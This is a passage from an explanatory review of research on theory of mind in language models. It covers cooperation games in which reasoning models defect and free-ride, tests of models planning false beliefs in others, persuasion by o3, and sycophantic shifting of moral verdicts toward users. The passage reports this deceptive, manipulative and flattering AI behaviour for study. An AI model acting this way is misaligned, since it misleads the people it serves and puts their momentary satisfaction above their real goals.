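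Language models can now reason at length before they act, which might make them more considerate or more calculating. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that reason first with similar models that answer directly. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the other, who receives double. In its public goods game, each of four players keeps 100 points or contributes them to a pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model gave or contributed.

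| | Prisoner's Dilemma, direct | Prisoner's Dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, direct | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking) | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

The effect also appears within a single model. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason in fifteen steps, its contributions to the public good fell from 96% to 33%. Over ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but the group earned less.

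These results provide little evidence about theory of mind. A player can work out, without thinking about the other player's mind, that keeping the points earns a higher score in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The experiments also didn't measure what the models believed about their partners. The results do show that a model can get better at working out its own advantage without becoming more concerned for others. In the repeated game, a better partner model might even have helped. GPT-4o contributed less and less when it played with o1, and a player who foresaw this decline would have had a reason to contribute.

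Reasoning isn't the main influence on cooperation either. Claude cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it, and DeepSeek's model rarely cooperated even when it answered directly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that the company behind a model explains more of the variation in cooperation than the model's reasoning ability, size or generation. It also puts the human cooperation rate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas at about 37%, so GPT-4o cooperated far more often than people usually do, and o1 far less often.

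Newer reasoning models cooperate with some partners and mostly defect against others. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the cooperation rates of Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 averaged 91.2% with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. This is sensible, but it doesn't by itself show that the models reason about their partners, because tit-for-tat, which has no partner model, would also treat the two kinds differently.

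### Planning what someone will believe

To deceive someone deliberately, an agent must predict what that person will believe after it acts. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can plan this way. Each model received a goal such as "Ava believes that Liam is in the lobby, but he is in the kitchen". The model could move people and objects between rooms, which controlled who saw what, but it couldn't tell anyone anything.

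The researchers also turned each goal into a story with questions about who believed what. The table shows the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| | Answered every question correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Gemini was the best of the four at answering and the worst at acting, so a test of literal theory of mind would have been a poor way to rank these models for this purpose. GPT-5 was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, although its success varied more between settings, such as a hotel or a hospital. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, which can probably do more.

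People and models both found it easier to produce true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this good news for alignment, but it offers limited reassurance. False beliefs are harder to produce because the planner has to keep information from someone, so the gap reflects planning skill rather than reluctance to deceive, and it was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other leading models. The test doesn't show whether a model would choose to deceive anyone, since the researchers set all the goals and the characters went wherever the model sent them. False beliefs also aren't always harmful. If Ana is planning a surprise party for Ben, a good assistant will keep the restaurant's confirmation off their shared calendar.

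A model can also influence people without planning around what they think. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's o3 and human participants could persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did very well if the researchers gave it information about what the target knew and valued. If o3 had to find this out, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well. But o3 persuaded human targets better than people did, and significantly so when it had this information.

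Moore and colleagues think o3 may have relied on rhetoric. If so, an assistant with a poor partner model could still be manipulative, and keeping theory of mind out of AI systems wouldn't make them safe.

### Telling people what they want to hear

Suppose Ana shows the assistant her speech for Ben's birthday, which includes a joke that will hurt him. The assistant predicts that she would like to hear that the speech is perfect, so it tells her that. It has used an accurate model of her reaction to please her, when she wanted the party to go well.

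Street warns that a system able to predict people's reactions may put their immediate satisfaction ahead of their longer-term goals. In Street's example, a voter wants to choose the best candidate for the community but prefers answers that don't challenge the political biases that interfere with that choice. Training a model on responses users like may reinforce the problem.

Tennant and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested shifted their moral verdicts towards the user's view. This is evidence of such flattery, but it doesn't show that a partner model caused the shift. The user had stated an opinion, so a simple habit of agreeing would have had the same effect. A more telling experiment would leave the opinion unstated and test whether models still moved towards it.

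A better partner model could make flattery harder to notice, because the assistant could anticipate objections the user never voices. Zeng and colleagues rewarded their complaint-predicting assistant for doing the task well, which encouraged it to fix real faults. If they had rewarded it only for avoiding complaints, the same method could have taught it to leave out unwelcome facts. Developers should therefore reward the assistant for how Ben's party turns out, as far as they can measure that, and not for how Ana feels when she reads the reply.

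### Whether better partner models also protect people

Better partner models could also reduce these risks by helping agents detect deception and repair misunderstandings. The bargaining simulations partly support this. The receiver that lost money to simple bargainers did well against the deceptive sender because it recognized the pretence and refused low offers. But it did so by deceiving the sender, pretending to be harder to satisfy than it was. Its deeper reasoning reduced the sender's advantage but didn't make either agent more honest.

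Theory of mind seems to help human liars more than the people they lie to. According to *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, children who lie better also do better on theory-of-mind stories, yet people are generally poor at detecting deception. Work on the ℵ-IPOMDP suggests that an agent can catch some deception by checking whether another agent's behaviour fits its expectations, without a deeper model of the deceiver, but this currently raises too many false alarms.

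The case for repairing misunderstandings is stronger, because both sides usually want the repair to succeed. Street expects theory of mind to be most useful when a request doesn't convey what the user means. Street also notes that a language model has fewer cues than a person, who can see a face and hear a tone of voice. The assistant can make up for some of this by asking questions. If Ben turns down three Italian restaurants, it could ask whether he is tired of pasta or finds the prices too high. His answer would correct a mistaken model of him, and he has no reason to mislead an assistant that works for him. If the assistant worked for the restaurant, it could use the same question to find out how much he would pay.
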